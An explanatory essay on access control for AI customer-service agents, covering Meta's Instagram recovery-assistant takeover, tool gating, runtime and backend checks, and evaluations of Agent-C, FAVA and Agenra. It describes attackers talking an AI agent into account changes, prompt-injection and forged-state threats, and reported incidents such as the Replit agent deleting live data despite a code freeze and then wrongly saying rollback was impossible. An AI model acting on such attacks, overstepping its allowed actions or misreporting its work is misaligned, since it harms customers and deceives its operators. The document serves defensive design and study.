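The Decoder called the attack a form of prompt injection. Willison (2026) doubted that it qualified, and his view seems the better one. The attackers asked for an account change in plain words, without needing to hide an instruction in a document, and the system carried it out. If Meta's explanation is correct, the missing comparison was an ordinary software bug, and a more capable model would have been a poor substitute for making that comparison.

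Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and made affected users authenticate again. It promised to compare addresses with account records before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery processes on its other services. Meta paused only this recovery tool and kept its other support AI running, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). In 2026, researchers also reported ways to bypass verification in support agents that companies had deployed.

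### What a code to a new address proves

According to The Decoder, Meta's assistant ran a check by sending an eight-digit code to the address the attacker had given, and the attacker received it. Receiving a code at a new address proves only that the person controls that address, not that they own the account, because the address has no previous connection to the account's owner.

When the bank's first customer changes her phone number, she must first prove her identity by some other means, such as the approval in the app. The bank can then text a code to the new number to check that she typed it correctly and can receive messages there. If the bank relied on the code alone, anyone with a working phone could take over the account.

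The CyberSec Guru called the Meta incident a case of the confused deputy, in which someone gets a privileged program to use its permissions for a person who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to a protected folder, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user with no access to the folder told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The compiler had no way to check whether the user was allowed to write there, so it used its own permission and overwrote the bills.

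A support agent is in much the same position. It needs to be able to change any customer's account, because any customer may ask, but each person should be able to change only their own. Taking the customer from `state.account` also protects other customers' accounts, since an anonymous visitor has no verified account for a tool to change.

A simpler way to protect password resets is for the bank to write a reset tool that accepts no address and always sends the link to the contact on file. Meta promised to compare the supplied address with the one on file, but programmers can forget a comparison or leave it out of one of several code paths, as Meta says happened. A tool that accepts no address doesn't need the comparison. The worst a stranger can then do with the tool is fill the real owner's inbox with links she didn't ask for.

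This doesn't help customers who really have lost access to the contact on file. NIST's guidelines give them several ways to recover the account, including recovery codes saved in advance, help from a person they named earlier, and a repeat of the original identity check. The bank could also wait a few days before completing the recovery and notify every contact on file in the meantime, so that the real owner can object. All of this is slow, and locked-out customers will hate it. Meta built its assistant largely to spare people that wait, and advertised answers in under five seconds, but the delay is justified when someone asks to move an account to an address that has never been linked to it.

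### Limits on guessing

A six-digit one-time code has a million possible values, so someone with three guesses has a three-in-a-million chance of getting it right. That is safe only if they can't get more guesses by starting new chats. If each new chat brings a fresh code and three more guesses, a program that opens 10,000 chats has about a 3% chance of getting in.

The bank should count failed verification attempts per account across every channel. If it allows three failures each in chat, on the phone, on its website and in its app, it allows twelve in total. The simplest remedy is for all four channels to use one identity service that keeps the count. Human staff also need to see the count, because a stranger locked out of the chat will often try the phone next and sound convincing.

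The right limit on failed attempts depends on how many answers are possible. NIST's guidelines allow up to 100 consecutive failures with one authenticator on one account. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at random six-digit codes has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one right. For the last four digits of a card, which don't change between attempts, the chance is 1 in 100.

Counting failed attempts per account doesn't catch someone who spreads guesses over many accounts. Three attempts at a four-digit number on each of 100,000 accounts would open about 30 of them, and no single account would look unusual. The bank therefore also has to watch the total number of failures and the number from each device or network.

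The bank can lock only the verification method that failed, which makes it harder for a malicious stranger to lock a customer out. For example, after several wrong codes, the bank stops accepting codes for account 3318, but the holder can still verify his identity at a branch with his passport.

The system should limit how many challenges it sends, even if nobody answers them wrongly, because a customer who gets thirty approval prompts in one evening may tap "approve" just to make them stop.

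## Where the gate is enforced

Passing an identity check only changes the state record. Some part of the system then has to use that record to allow or block each action. Designers can put this gate in the model's instructions, in its list of available tools, in the runtime's check of each tool call, or in the backend function that performs the action.

The bank's first customer has just given her date of birth and postcode but hasn't yet approved the prompt in the bank's app. She is at the weak level, and she asks to change her phone number.

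### Instructions that change with the stage

The runtime can build the model's instructions from the state record before every turn. At the weak level, the instructions might include "Don't change the phone number yet. Ask the customer to approve the prompt in her app." Once she approves the prompt, the runtime replaces those lines with "Read the new number back and ask her to confirm it."

This helps the conversation because the model can tell her what comes next before she runs into an obstacle. It probably also prevents some mistakes, since the model doesn't have to work out which of the bank's rules apply yet.

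But nothing enforces the instruction. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* warns developers that the model can call any available action, even one they never told it to use. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the Agentforce product at Salesforce, describe a troubleshooting agent that must fetch the repair steps before using them. They found that telling the model to "always" fetch the steps first wasn't enough, because it may still pick a different order, so they added filters on the actions instead.

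### The list of tools the model can see

The runtime can leave `change_phone` out of the tool list until the customer qualifies. In Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents, the bank's rule could look like this:

```
actions:
    change_phone: @actions.change_phone
        available when @variables.level == "strong" and @variables.changes_made == 0
        with account = @variables.account
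        with new_number = @variables.confirmed_number
```

While the condition is false, Salesforce removes the action from the list the model receives. The two `with` lines fill in the arguments from variables. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* also recommends this when the code already has the values.

The condition also has to become false again after the change. Agentforce doesn't automatically hide an action once the model has used it, and Salesforce warns that a model may keep calling an action whose condition stays true. Here the second half of the condition closes the gate, as long as code, not the model, updates `changes_made`.

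Salesforce says the model can't call an action it can't access. Whether that holds depends on how the runtime handles a call to a tool that isn't on the model's list, because models do make such calls. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models a list of ten tools and 60 requests. The models invented a tool name three times in 600 attempts when they used an interface that steers them towards the listed tools and their formats, and 34 times when they wrote their calls as plain text for another program to parse. Iyer wrote the requests to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

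A call to an invented function such as `wipe_disk` usually does no harm, because no function has that name. A call to `change_phone` is more dangerous, because the function exists and the model may reuse its name from earlier in the chat. The runtime therefore has to check each call against the list of tools it sent for that turn, not just against all the functions it can run. In a scripted test, checking only that the tool existed and its arguments had the right form let through every call to a real tool outside that list.

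Another gap arises because a model may request several tools in one response. It could request `change_phone` twice, and both calls would name a tool on the list because the runtime built the list before either call ran.

### The runtime's check of each call

The `allow` function from the bank example runs after the model has named a tool and filled in any arguments. If the model requests two changes at once, it allows the first and refuses the second, because `changes_made` is already 1. The research system Agent-C applies its rules slightly earlier, while the model is still generating the call.

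A check on the call can also use facts that don't exist when the runtime builds the tool list. Amazon Web Services' *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule that lets a user called John process refunds below $500. John's name comes from his login token, but the amount isn't known until the model makes the call, so the tool list can't enforce the limit. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* says the gateway lists a tool if its policies would permit a call to it in at least some circumstances, then decides separately on each call. The gateway would therefore list the refund tool for John's agent but refuse a request for a $600 refund.

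If planted text leads the model to request a $450 refund that nobody is owed, the call satisfies the rule, so the gate would not block it. The bank's requirement that the customer confirm the exact number makes this misuse harder, because the attacker has to deceive the customer as well as manipulate the model.

The gateway blocks tool calls by default, but AWS claims enforcement only for calls routed through it. Its policies apply to tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Services can also use the protocol to offer documents and ready-made prompts, which AWS says the gateway always allows. If a bank published customer files as documents instead of providing a lookup tool, the gateway's policies would not check access to them.

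### Hidden or refused

If the runtime hides `change_phone`, the model may have no indication that the bank can change phone numbers in chat. It may tell the customer that the bank doesn't offer this, and she may give up without learning that one tap in the app would have been enough. If the tool is visible, the model can request it and the runtime can return "level too low, strong required". The model can then tell her that she needs stronger verification.

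Hiding a tool doesn't have to lead to a false denial. Salesforce's *AvailableWhenFiltering* includes a sample agent for support tickets. When a user asks it to assign a ticket that somebody is already working on, the assign action is hidden, but the agent still explains that it can assign only new tickets and offers to do something else. Its instructions include the ticket's status and the user's role, and mention that the available actions depend on them. They don't include the exact rule, so the model either found it elsewhere in the agent's definition or guessed correctly. Salesforce ran these conversations on a live system, but a few examples chosen by the vendor are weak evidence of how often an agent would guess wrong. The bank can remove the need to guess by adding to the agent's instructions, "Customers can change their phone number here after approving a prompt in the app."

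The model also has to detect when a missing tool becomes available. *Critical-State RL* (2026) trains and tests models on conversations in which a required tool is missing at one turn and a standard message signals its return at a later one. The bank's runtime could similarly add the message "You can now change the phone number" when the customer reaches the strong level.

A model may try again after a refusal, especially one that explains nothing. In AWS's example, the model receives only a message that no policy applies to the request and that the gateway denied it by default. It might reasonably try different arguments or look for another tool. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, recommends returning the reason, the state the system observed and a proposed next step that the system hasn't carried out. The runtime should also count refusals and pass the conversation to a human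 after two or three. A vague answer is sometimes better, for example when the bank has blocked an account because it suspects fraud, since the fraudster may be reading it.

When customers can legitimately ask for a service, refusing with a reason seems better than hiding the tool. Hiding suits tools the user will never be allowed to use, such as staff tools. One of Salesforce's samples hides the route to a human agent from anyone who isn't verified. A bank shouldn't copy that, because a customer who can't pass the identity check is often the one who most needs a human.

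### What changing the list does to accuracy and cost

Giving a model fewer tools should reduce wrong choices, but it matters which tools remain. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four models 102 tasks involving calendars, emails and files, with a library of 100 tools. They compared several ways of choosing which tools the model could see at each step.

| Tools shown | Average number per step | Tasks completed |
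|---|---|---|
| The whole library | 100 | 83% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% |
| Every tool whose required inputs were available | 5.7 | 65% |
| Only the next tool on the shortest route to the goal | 1 | 99% |

The setup in the third row is the closest to a simple "available when" condition, and it did worse than showing the whole tool library. Babu and Iyer attribute this to tools that could run but didn't help with the task. That can't be the whole explanation, because models shown the whole library were given those tools too.

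The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the model saw only one tool and was told to choose exactly one. The filter had already chosen the tool, using a complete description of what each tool needs and produces. The tools were also simulated, and the models are now old. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible, while the one-tool filter raised the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku from 48% to 94%. Hiding some of a bank's dozen tools would probably improve a current model's accuracy only slightly. OpenAI suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, but calls this a soft suggestion.

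Changing the list can also make the agent slower and more expensive because it can interfere with prompt caching. Model providers save the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured the savings in *Don't Break the Cache*, using long web research tasks with a 10,000-token set of instructions. With the best caching method for each of four models, costs fell by 41% to 80%, and the first part of a reply arrived 6% to 31% sooner.

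Tool definitions come at the start of the prompt, and Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* states that modifying them invalidates the entire cache, including the instructions and the conversation. But the bank's tool list changes only two or three times in a session, so the agent loses the saving on only a few turns. Lumer and colleagues compared caching with no caching at all, which is a much bigger difference than losing the cache on a few turns.

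Developers can also avoid the problem with OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting, which leaves the tool list unchanged but restricts which tools the model may call. This preserves the cache, and the model can still read the description of `change_phone` and tell the customer that the service exists. Combined with the runtime's check, this looks like the best option for the bank. Anthropic lets developers defer tools, so that a tool's definition is added to the conversation only when the model searches for it. That also preserves the cache, but deferring a tool isn't a gate, because the model decides when to search.

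### The backend function

The runtime's check protects the phone number only when the request comes through the runtime. The bank's mobile app, its call-centre software and a second agent used by the fraud team may all call the same function to write a new number. The UT Austin lecture gives the example of a program that publishes grades by calling a university's course system directly. The program isn't making a tool call, so none of the agent's permission rules apply.

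An agent can similarly get around the limits on its named tools if it also has a general one, such as a command line. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit was building software for the company SaaStr and had been told repeatedly to freeze the code. It ran a database command anyway, erasing live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. According to the lecture, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credentials worked on the live database.

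The function that writes the number therefore needs its own check, and the agent's credentials should reach no further than its job. If the function simply asked the agent's state record whether the customer was verified, it would repeat any mistake in that record. It would be safer to require a signed approval from the bank's identity service:

1. The prompt in the customer's app shows the new number, and she approves it.
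2. The identity service signs an approval that contains account 2071, the new number, an expiry time and a random value that works once.
3. The runtime passes the approval to the function along with the request.
4. The function verifies the signature, compares the account and number with the request, and refuses an expired or used approval.

In the lecture, human reviewers' approvals work in much the same way, with a fingerprint of the exact action and a 15-minute limit. An attacker who wrote `level = strong` into the agent's record would get past the runtime but fail here, because they couldn't produce the signature. The call-centre software would need an approval too.

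This gate takes more work than the others, often in an old system that another team owns. It would be excessive for looking up opening hours. The lecture sorts actions by how much harm they can do and how easily somebody can undo them. Reading and drafting run automatically, publishing a grade requires a person to approve that exact action, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure.

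For the customer, a backend check is also a poor substitute for the earlier gates. By the time the backend rejects the request, the agent may already have told her that the change is under way, and the model may get back only an error code it can't explain.

### When the state record is unavailable

The phone number gate has to fail closed, which means it blocks an action when it can't get the facts it needs, rather than failing open and letting the action through. If the database that holds the state record stops responding at 14:06, just as the model requests the change, the gate has to block the change even though the chat shows that the customer passed her check four minutes earlier.

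AWS's gateway does this for rules that depend on earlier calls. It groups calls by a session identifier, and if such a rule exists and the identifier is missing, the request fails. The program that calls the gateway must create the identifier. If it sent a new one with each call, every call would presumably look like the first in its session. The runtime should choose the identifier, because a browser or a model could change it to escape a limit.

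Default values can make a gate fail open. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, the variable that opens the gate starts as false, so the gate stays closed if the record is lost or new. But a counter check such as `changes_made == 0` passes in a new record. The bank is partly protected because a new record also resets the verification level. The resort agent's loyalty credit has no such protection, so a lost record would allow a second credit, just as a new chat does. Storing permission as a single-use grant avoids this because a new record contains no grants.

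Failing closed hurts honest customers during an outage, including one whose phone has just been stolen. In the UT Austin lecture's approach, an unavailable operator never counts as permission, but there can be an emergency route with stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards. Meanwhile, the agent can still answer questions that don't need the record. It should also tell the customer that the system is down, because if it says she isn't verified, she will waste time repeating the check.

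### What the agent says

A gate on tools can keep private data out of a conversation. If the runtime refuses `look_up_balance` until the customer is verified, the real balance never enters the context window, so the model can't reveal it. But the model can still make up a balance. It can also tell her that her number has changed when the runtime refused the tool call, or promise that a colleague will ring tomorrow when it has no tool for arranging phone calls. After erasing SaaStr's records, the Replit agent wrongly said that rollback was impossible, but a restore later worked.

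Such statements can do damage. A customer who believes the bank has her new number may throw away her old SIM card and then be unable to receive the bank's codes.

An output check examines the reply before the customer sees it. Agentforce has one, which Kharrat and van Leuken describe as the last step before sending. It checks that the reply is based on information from actions or instructions, follows the agent's guidelines and stays within the agent's job. Salesforce lists this validation among the steps that call a language model, so it takes extra time and can make mistakes. It may well catch an invented balance, because it can compare the balance with a tool result or detect that none exists. The promised phone call is harder to check, because nothing in the system shows whether a colleague will call.

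Ordinary code is more reliable but can check much less. It can compare an amount in the reply with the amount a tool returned, but it will struggle to recognise every way of claiming that the number has changed, such as "all sorted!"

It is better for the runtime to write the few most important sentences itself. In Salesforce's transfer example, when the customer's balance is too low, the script calculates the shortfall and builds the message from stored values, and the model only delivers it. The bank could write "Your registered number now ends in 0142" and send it only after the backend confirms the change. It could also display this message outside the chat text, where the model can't reword it. The UT Austin lecture recommends keeping a receipt for every action and comparing it with what happened, because the agent's own report isn't evidence.

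An output check also has to run on every reply. Agentforce lets developers add code that runs after the model responds, and Salesforce recommends it for enforcing business rules. But if a developer marks an action's output for display to the user, the platform can end the turn before that code runs. Even when an output check does run, it can correct what the customer hears about a phone number change but can't undo the change.

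### Four gates and four faults

The table shows how much protection each gate gives by itself. "Forged state" means an attacker has written a false value, such as `level = strong`, into the state record.

| Gate | Model error | Prompt injection | Forged state | Direct backend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the stage | Makes errors rarer | Little protection | None; the model gets the wrong instructions | None |
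| Tool list | Blocks hidden tools if the runtime rejects unlisted names; misses wrong arguments | Blocks hidden tools on the same condition; visible tools remain open to misuse | None; the tool appears on the list | None |
| Runtime check | Blocks calls that break a rule | Blocks calls that break a rule, but not harmful calls that the rules allow | None; the call passes | None |
| Backend check | Blocks calls without a matching approval | Blocks calls without a matching approval, unless the attacker also deceives the customer | Blocks the call if the function verifies a signed approval | Blocks calls without a matching approval |

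## How rules about order are written and checked

Many of the bank's rules concern order. The strong check must come before the change, and no second change may follow the first. The simplest way to write such rules is as a state machine, which lists the stages a conversation can be in and the events that move it between them. It can be laid out as a table in which each cell gives the next stage or the runtime's response.

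| Stage | Customer passes weak check | Customer passes strong check | Customer confirms a number | Model requests `change_phone` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Weak | Strong | no move | refuse |
| Weak | no move | Strong | no move | refuse |
| Strong | no move | no move | Confirmed | refuse |
| Confirmed | no move | no move | Confirmed, with the latest number | allow if the number matches, then Changed |
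| Changed | no move | no move | no move | refuse |

When the session expires, every stage moves to Expired, where the runtime refuses everything and the customer has to open a new chat.

Suppose a stranger gives the customer's date of birth and postcode, tells the agent a new number, says "yes, that's right" when the agent reads it back, and asks for the change. The date of birth and postcode move the conversation to Weak. The "yes" doesn't change that state, because Weak has no transition for that event. The conversation is still at Weak when the request for `change_phone` arrives, so the runtime refuses it. Saying that he passed the strong check earlier wouldn't help the stranger, because the table doesn't take customers' claims into account.

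A designer who fills in every cell has to settle cases that are easy to overlook. The bank's original `next_state` function stores a confirmed number at any verification level, so a customer who confirms first and passes the strong check afterwards can go straight to the change. The table requires her to confirm again. Both versions are safe, but the bank should choose between them deliberately.

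### What a runtime can enforce by refusing

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Because such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far, it can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that some bad thing never happens.

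"Never change a number before the strong check" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of the change. Rules that grant access according to earlier actions are also safety properties, and Basin (2012) gives them as an example of what Schneider's monitors can enforce. Schneider's example is a two-state machine that stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. This would prevent Muruaga's agent from emailing confidential documents to an outsider, but it would also block any other email the agent tried to send after reading a file.

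By contrast, no finite history can violate the rule "verification will eventually succeed", because a customer who hasn't passed by 14:30 may still pass at 14:31. Refusing tool calls can't make her pass, either. Schneider makes a similar point about availability. A rule that nobody waits forever for a resource is not a safety property, but a rule with a maximum waiting time is, because it is violated when the time runs out. The bank could set a ten-minute limit for verification. Its runtime can't stop time from passing, but it can transfer the customer to a human before the limit.

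Schneider shows that a monitor that sees one execution at a time also can't enforce rules that depend on comparing executions. For example, the bank doesn't want a stranger to learn from the agent's replies whether an account exists. No single conversation can violate this rule, because it depends on whether the agent would reply differently for a real account than for an invented one. The bank instead enforces the rule by making the replies identical in both cases.

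*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor that can suppress and insert actions, as well as stop a program, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose the bank wants every change of phone number to be followed by a warning text to the old number. If the model is responsible for sending the text, it may fail to do it, and refusing other calls won't send it. A runtime that can insert actions can send the text itself. It could also turn the rule into a safety property by refusing the change until the text has gone out. But no monitor can insert the customer's approval in the app, because only she can give it.

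Ligatti and colleagues also give two tests for any monitor. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves behaviour that already obeys the rule essentially unchanged. A runtime that refuses every request is sound but useless to customers. Schneider warns that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one but may forbid harmless actions.

### Agent-C

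A full table gets tedious when an agent has a dozen tools, so developers can instead write separate rules about the trace. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, Agent-C. For each call, its trace stores the tool's name, the arguments, any relevant facts read from the backend just before the call, and the tool's output.

The most useful type of rule is `before`. Leaving out an optional condition on when the rule applies, it has this meaning:

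before(P, Q, φ) ⇔ for every time t: tool(t) = P ⇒ there is a time s < t with tool(s) = Q and φ(s, t)

One type of rule requires the agent to have called tool Q before any call to tool P, and the two calls must satisfy a condition φ. Other types require a later call, require two calls in sequence, or restrict every call to a tool. Developers can also combine rules with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the bank could forbid a second change with a rule that the sequence `change_phone`, `change_phone` must not occur.

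The condition φ can include state checks, small functions that read the backend without changing it. They matter because the trace often lacks the facts a rule needs. In one test, a customer, Mia Garcia, asked for a refund to her PayPal account, although the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but tried to make the refund anyway. With Agent-C, a state check compared the PayPal account with the payment method on the order, and the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

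The main worked example concerns Sofia Li, who wants to return a digital camera. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
before get_order_details(order)
    an earlier call to find_user_id_by_email must exist, where
        its output is a user ID, not an error
        that user owns the order          (state check)
        the order exists                  (state check)
```

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is". It then gives them to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. With Sofia's order, the process runs roughly as follows:

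1. Sofia gives her order number, and the model proposes `get_order_details` as the first call. Agent-C looks up who owns the order and adds the proposed call to the trace at time 1.
2. The rule now requires a call before time 1, and there isn't one. The conditions contradict each other, so Agent-C discards the call before it reaches the shop's database.
3. The model tries again. It gets Sofia's email address and calls `find_user_id_by_email`, which returns her user ID. This becomes the call at time 1.
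4. The model proposes `get_order_details` again, now at time 2. The earlier call exists and its output matches the order's owner, so the conditions can all hold and the call goes ahead.

If the order belonged to someone else, the lookup would return the wrong user ID and Agent-C would keep refusing.

The solver tests whether some continuation of the trace could satisfy all the rules. If the trace had to satisfy them already, a rule that an agent must close each file after opening it would forbid opening any file, because the agent wouldn't have closed it yet.

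When Agent-C refuses a call from an open model, it can delete the call from the text the model is generating, make the same call less likely, and have the model continue from there. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders enough access for that, so with their models Agent-C waits for the complete call, checks it, and sends the whole prompt again if the call breaks a rule. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error message that the model can read on its next turn.

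Deleting part of the text works better than starting again. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the agent completed 42.1% of the retail tasks with deletion and 36.5% with restarting. Restarting also produced about two-thirds more output.

*Sapien* (2026) takes the opposite approach and describes the sequences of calls an agent may make. Its rules are regular expressions, a notation for patterns in a sequence, extended to carry values from one call to the next. The runtime allows a call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, could begin a permitted sequence. For the phone number, the permitted sequence would be the strong check, confirmation of number *n*, then a change to the same *n*. This blocks harmful sequences that the rule writers didn't anticipate, but also harmless ones they didn't think to include.

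### Results on customer service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow a company's written policy. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 more for each. In the added tasks, the customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as the details of someone else's order. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the rules.

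With Agent-C, conformance rose from 77.4% of tasks to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The lower figures combine ordinary and adversarial tasks. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, and it completed the harmful action in 5 of those 17.

The rules didn't stop the agents from doing their work. Kamath and colleagues report that the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their own results for each setting:

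| Ordinary tasks completed | Without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |

When these are weighted by the number of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from 66.1% to 69.3% and GPT-5 from 61.0% to 64.3%. Each model gains about three percentage points, so the conclusion holds, but the reported levels look too high.

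Restricting an agent helps it finish more tasks partly because a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. An agent that returns the camera without first looking up Sofia gets no credit, but the same return counts if Agent-C makes the agent do the lookup first.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other guards, but only on the open Qwen3 models. AgentSpec lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge the agent's actions against a policy in English. The table shows results on ordinary tasks for Qwen3-32B, the largest model in this comparison, and the average time per task across both settings.

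| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail tasks completed | Airline conformance | Airline tasks completed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |

DynaGuard did worst among the guards. In the test with Sofia's camera, it let the agent fetch her order immediately and disclose the details. It also seems to have interfered with legitimate work, since the agent completed fewer retail tasks with it than with no guard. AgentSpec came closer to Agent-C, and the agent completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C.

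These comparisons deserve some caution because Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules and set up DynaGuard themselves. AgentSpec's performance depends heavily on the tasks and the setup. When Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their system FAVA, AgentSpec's share of correct decisions ranged from 12.9% to 97.1% across four sets of tests.

### What the guarantee covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace obeys the rules and Agent-C allows a call, the trace still obeys them afterwards. A correct implementation should therefore score 100% with any model. The 100% scores are good evidence that the software works, but they provide little evidence about whether the rules protect customers.

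In Sofia's case, the rule treats `find_user_id_by_email` as authentication, but that tool only shows that an account with a given email address exists. Anyone who knows Sofia's address can get her order details, and Agent-C will correctly report that the agent followed the policy. The weakness comes from τ-bench, whose policy accepts an email address, or a name and postcode, as proof of identity. A bank could use the same type of rule but require the user to pass a strong identity check for the account.

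Translating a policy into logic can also lose part of it. The shop's policy allows a refund to an *existing* gift card. The published rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so another rule or the refund tool itself must do so. Kamath and colleagues call the rule a faithful translation, so even experts can easily miss such a gap.

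Some of the policies require the customer to agree before an action, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval in the trace. Because the model calls this tool, the model can record an approval the customer never gave. The `set_verified` tool has the same flaw, and logic applied to the trace cannot correct it.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules about history can depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write. The bank's rules about order, like its state record, should therefore rely only on named fields from particular services.

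Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the backend while it is working, which a busy bank can't promise.

The guarantee is weaker for rules about the future. If the model tries to end the conversation before making a call that an `after` rule requires, Agent-C can mark the session as ending in error, but the proof covers only sessions that end without an error. Schneider's limit applies here too, because Agent-C can detect the missing call but can't ensure that the model makes it.

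### From English to rules

Developers of coding agents already write many rules about order, mostly in English. Zhang and colleagues found such rules in the `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENT.md` instruction files of 90% of the projects they examined. They had first removed projects that were inactive, nearly empty or artificially popular, but they don't say how many were left, so readers can't tell how precise the percentage is.

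Their system FAVA tries to turn such English into rules that a solver can check. A language model extracts the permitted and forbidden actions, the data that needs protection and any required steps, along with the text that supports each one. Ordinary code converts the result into a graph of actions and data flows, and Z3 checks the graph before each action that has an effect. The instruction "don't commit code before the tests pass" becomes:

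granted(commit) ⇒ seen(tests passed) at an earlier step

FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases. It blocked 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones. The two largest test sets, OpenAgentSafety and OctoBench, depend mostly on tasks and instructions in ordinary language. FAVA allowed just 3 of the 72 harmless cases in those sets. On OpenAgentSafety it scored 84.4%, the same as a keyword filter that blocked everything.

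FAVA's errors came mainly from reading the English, not from the solver. It made no mistakes on 190 cases in which the test supplied labelled evidence about what the agent had done. In one case where it erred, it missed a project's own rules about tests and exports, so the solver had nothing to enforce and allowed the action. In another, it blocked an apology because the text quoted an offensive remark the user had supplied.

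Translation worked better for Kamath and colleagues, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the Agent-C rules from the retail policy. Qwen3-8B got the same scores with those rules as with the handwritten ones. But the retail policy is a single document written for the purpose, whereas a coding project's instructions are often indirect and scattered. A company needs to translate its policy only when the policy changes, so a person can check every rule against the original. The model can draft the rules, but the gift card example suggests that somebody should try to break them before they go live.

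### Rules that leave no way forward

A secure set of rules can still lock out an honest customer. For example, if the bank requires a code sent to the registered phone before it changes the number, a customer whose phone was stolen can't receive the code, so she can't register a new phone.

Rules can also block each other. If changing an address requires a confirmed phone number, and confirming a phone number requires an up-to-date address, a customer who has just moved and changed her phone number can do neither. A solver like Agent-C's won't report a contradiction, because an agent that never does either satisfies both rules.

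Kamath and colleagues point out that combining `before` rules can forbid more than the developer meant. Suppose the bank wants the agent to read the new number back, get a confirmation and then make the change. It might write one rule that the agent must get a confirmation before making a change, and another that the agent must read a number back before getting a confirmation. The second rule applies to every confirmation, so it also blocks the one for a new debit card, where there is no number to read.

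Designers can look for dead ends in a state machine by starting at each stage and following the transitions. Every stage should lead to a finished task or to a human. In the phone number table, the Changed stage leads to neither, so a customer who notices a wrong digit is stuck unless the bank adds a transition to a human. Designers should also check what each transition requires of the customer, because a customer whose phone was stolen can't follow a path that requires it.

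Shivakumar and colleagues automate part of this in Agenra. Their analyser searches for sequences of calls that do something forbidden and, separately, for sequences that finish the task. If it finds neither within its search limit, it labels the policy "vacuous", whereas a check for violations alone would give that policy a perfect score.

### Changing a rule without breaking a workflow

Changing a working rule can create a dead end. Agenra's main example is an agent that may delete two items, A and B, once each. The runtime keeps an ordered list of permissions, and each call consumes one use of the first matching permission that has any left. Suppose a developer widens the first permission to cover both items.

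| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B once; delete A once | Works | Second deletion refused |
| Delete A or B once; delete A once | Deletion of B refused | Works |

After the change, deleting A uses up the wider permission, and nothing is left for B. The developer only added a permission, but this broke a legitimate workflow and allowed a forbidden one. The bank could make the same mistake by widening "one change of address" to "one change of contact details" while keeping "one change of phone number". A customer who changed her phone number first could no longer change her address, and a thief could change the number twice.

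A test that tries each action separately won't reveal this, because the agent can still delete either A or B on its own. Deleting B and then A also works. The failure appears only when the agent deletes A before B.

A more sophisticated runtime can't always avoid the problem either. Suppose one permission covers action A or B, another covers A or C, and each works once. The agent requests A. Using the first permission rules out B afterwards, and using the second rules out C, but the runtime has to choose before the agent requests its next action. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that if the runtime can't reassign a permission after using it, no fixed method of choosing works for every workflow. A designer can avoid this by giving each action its own permission, although some organisations want a shared allowance.

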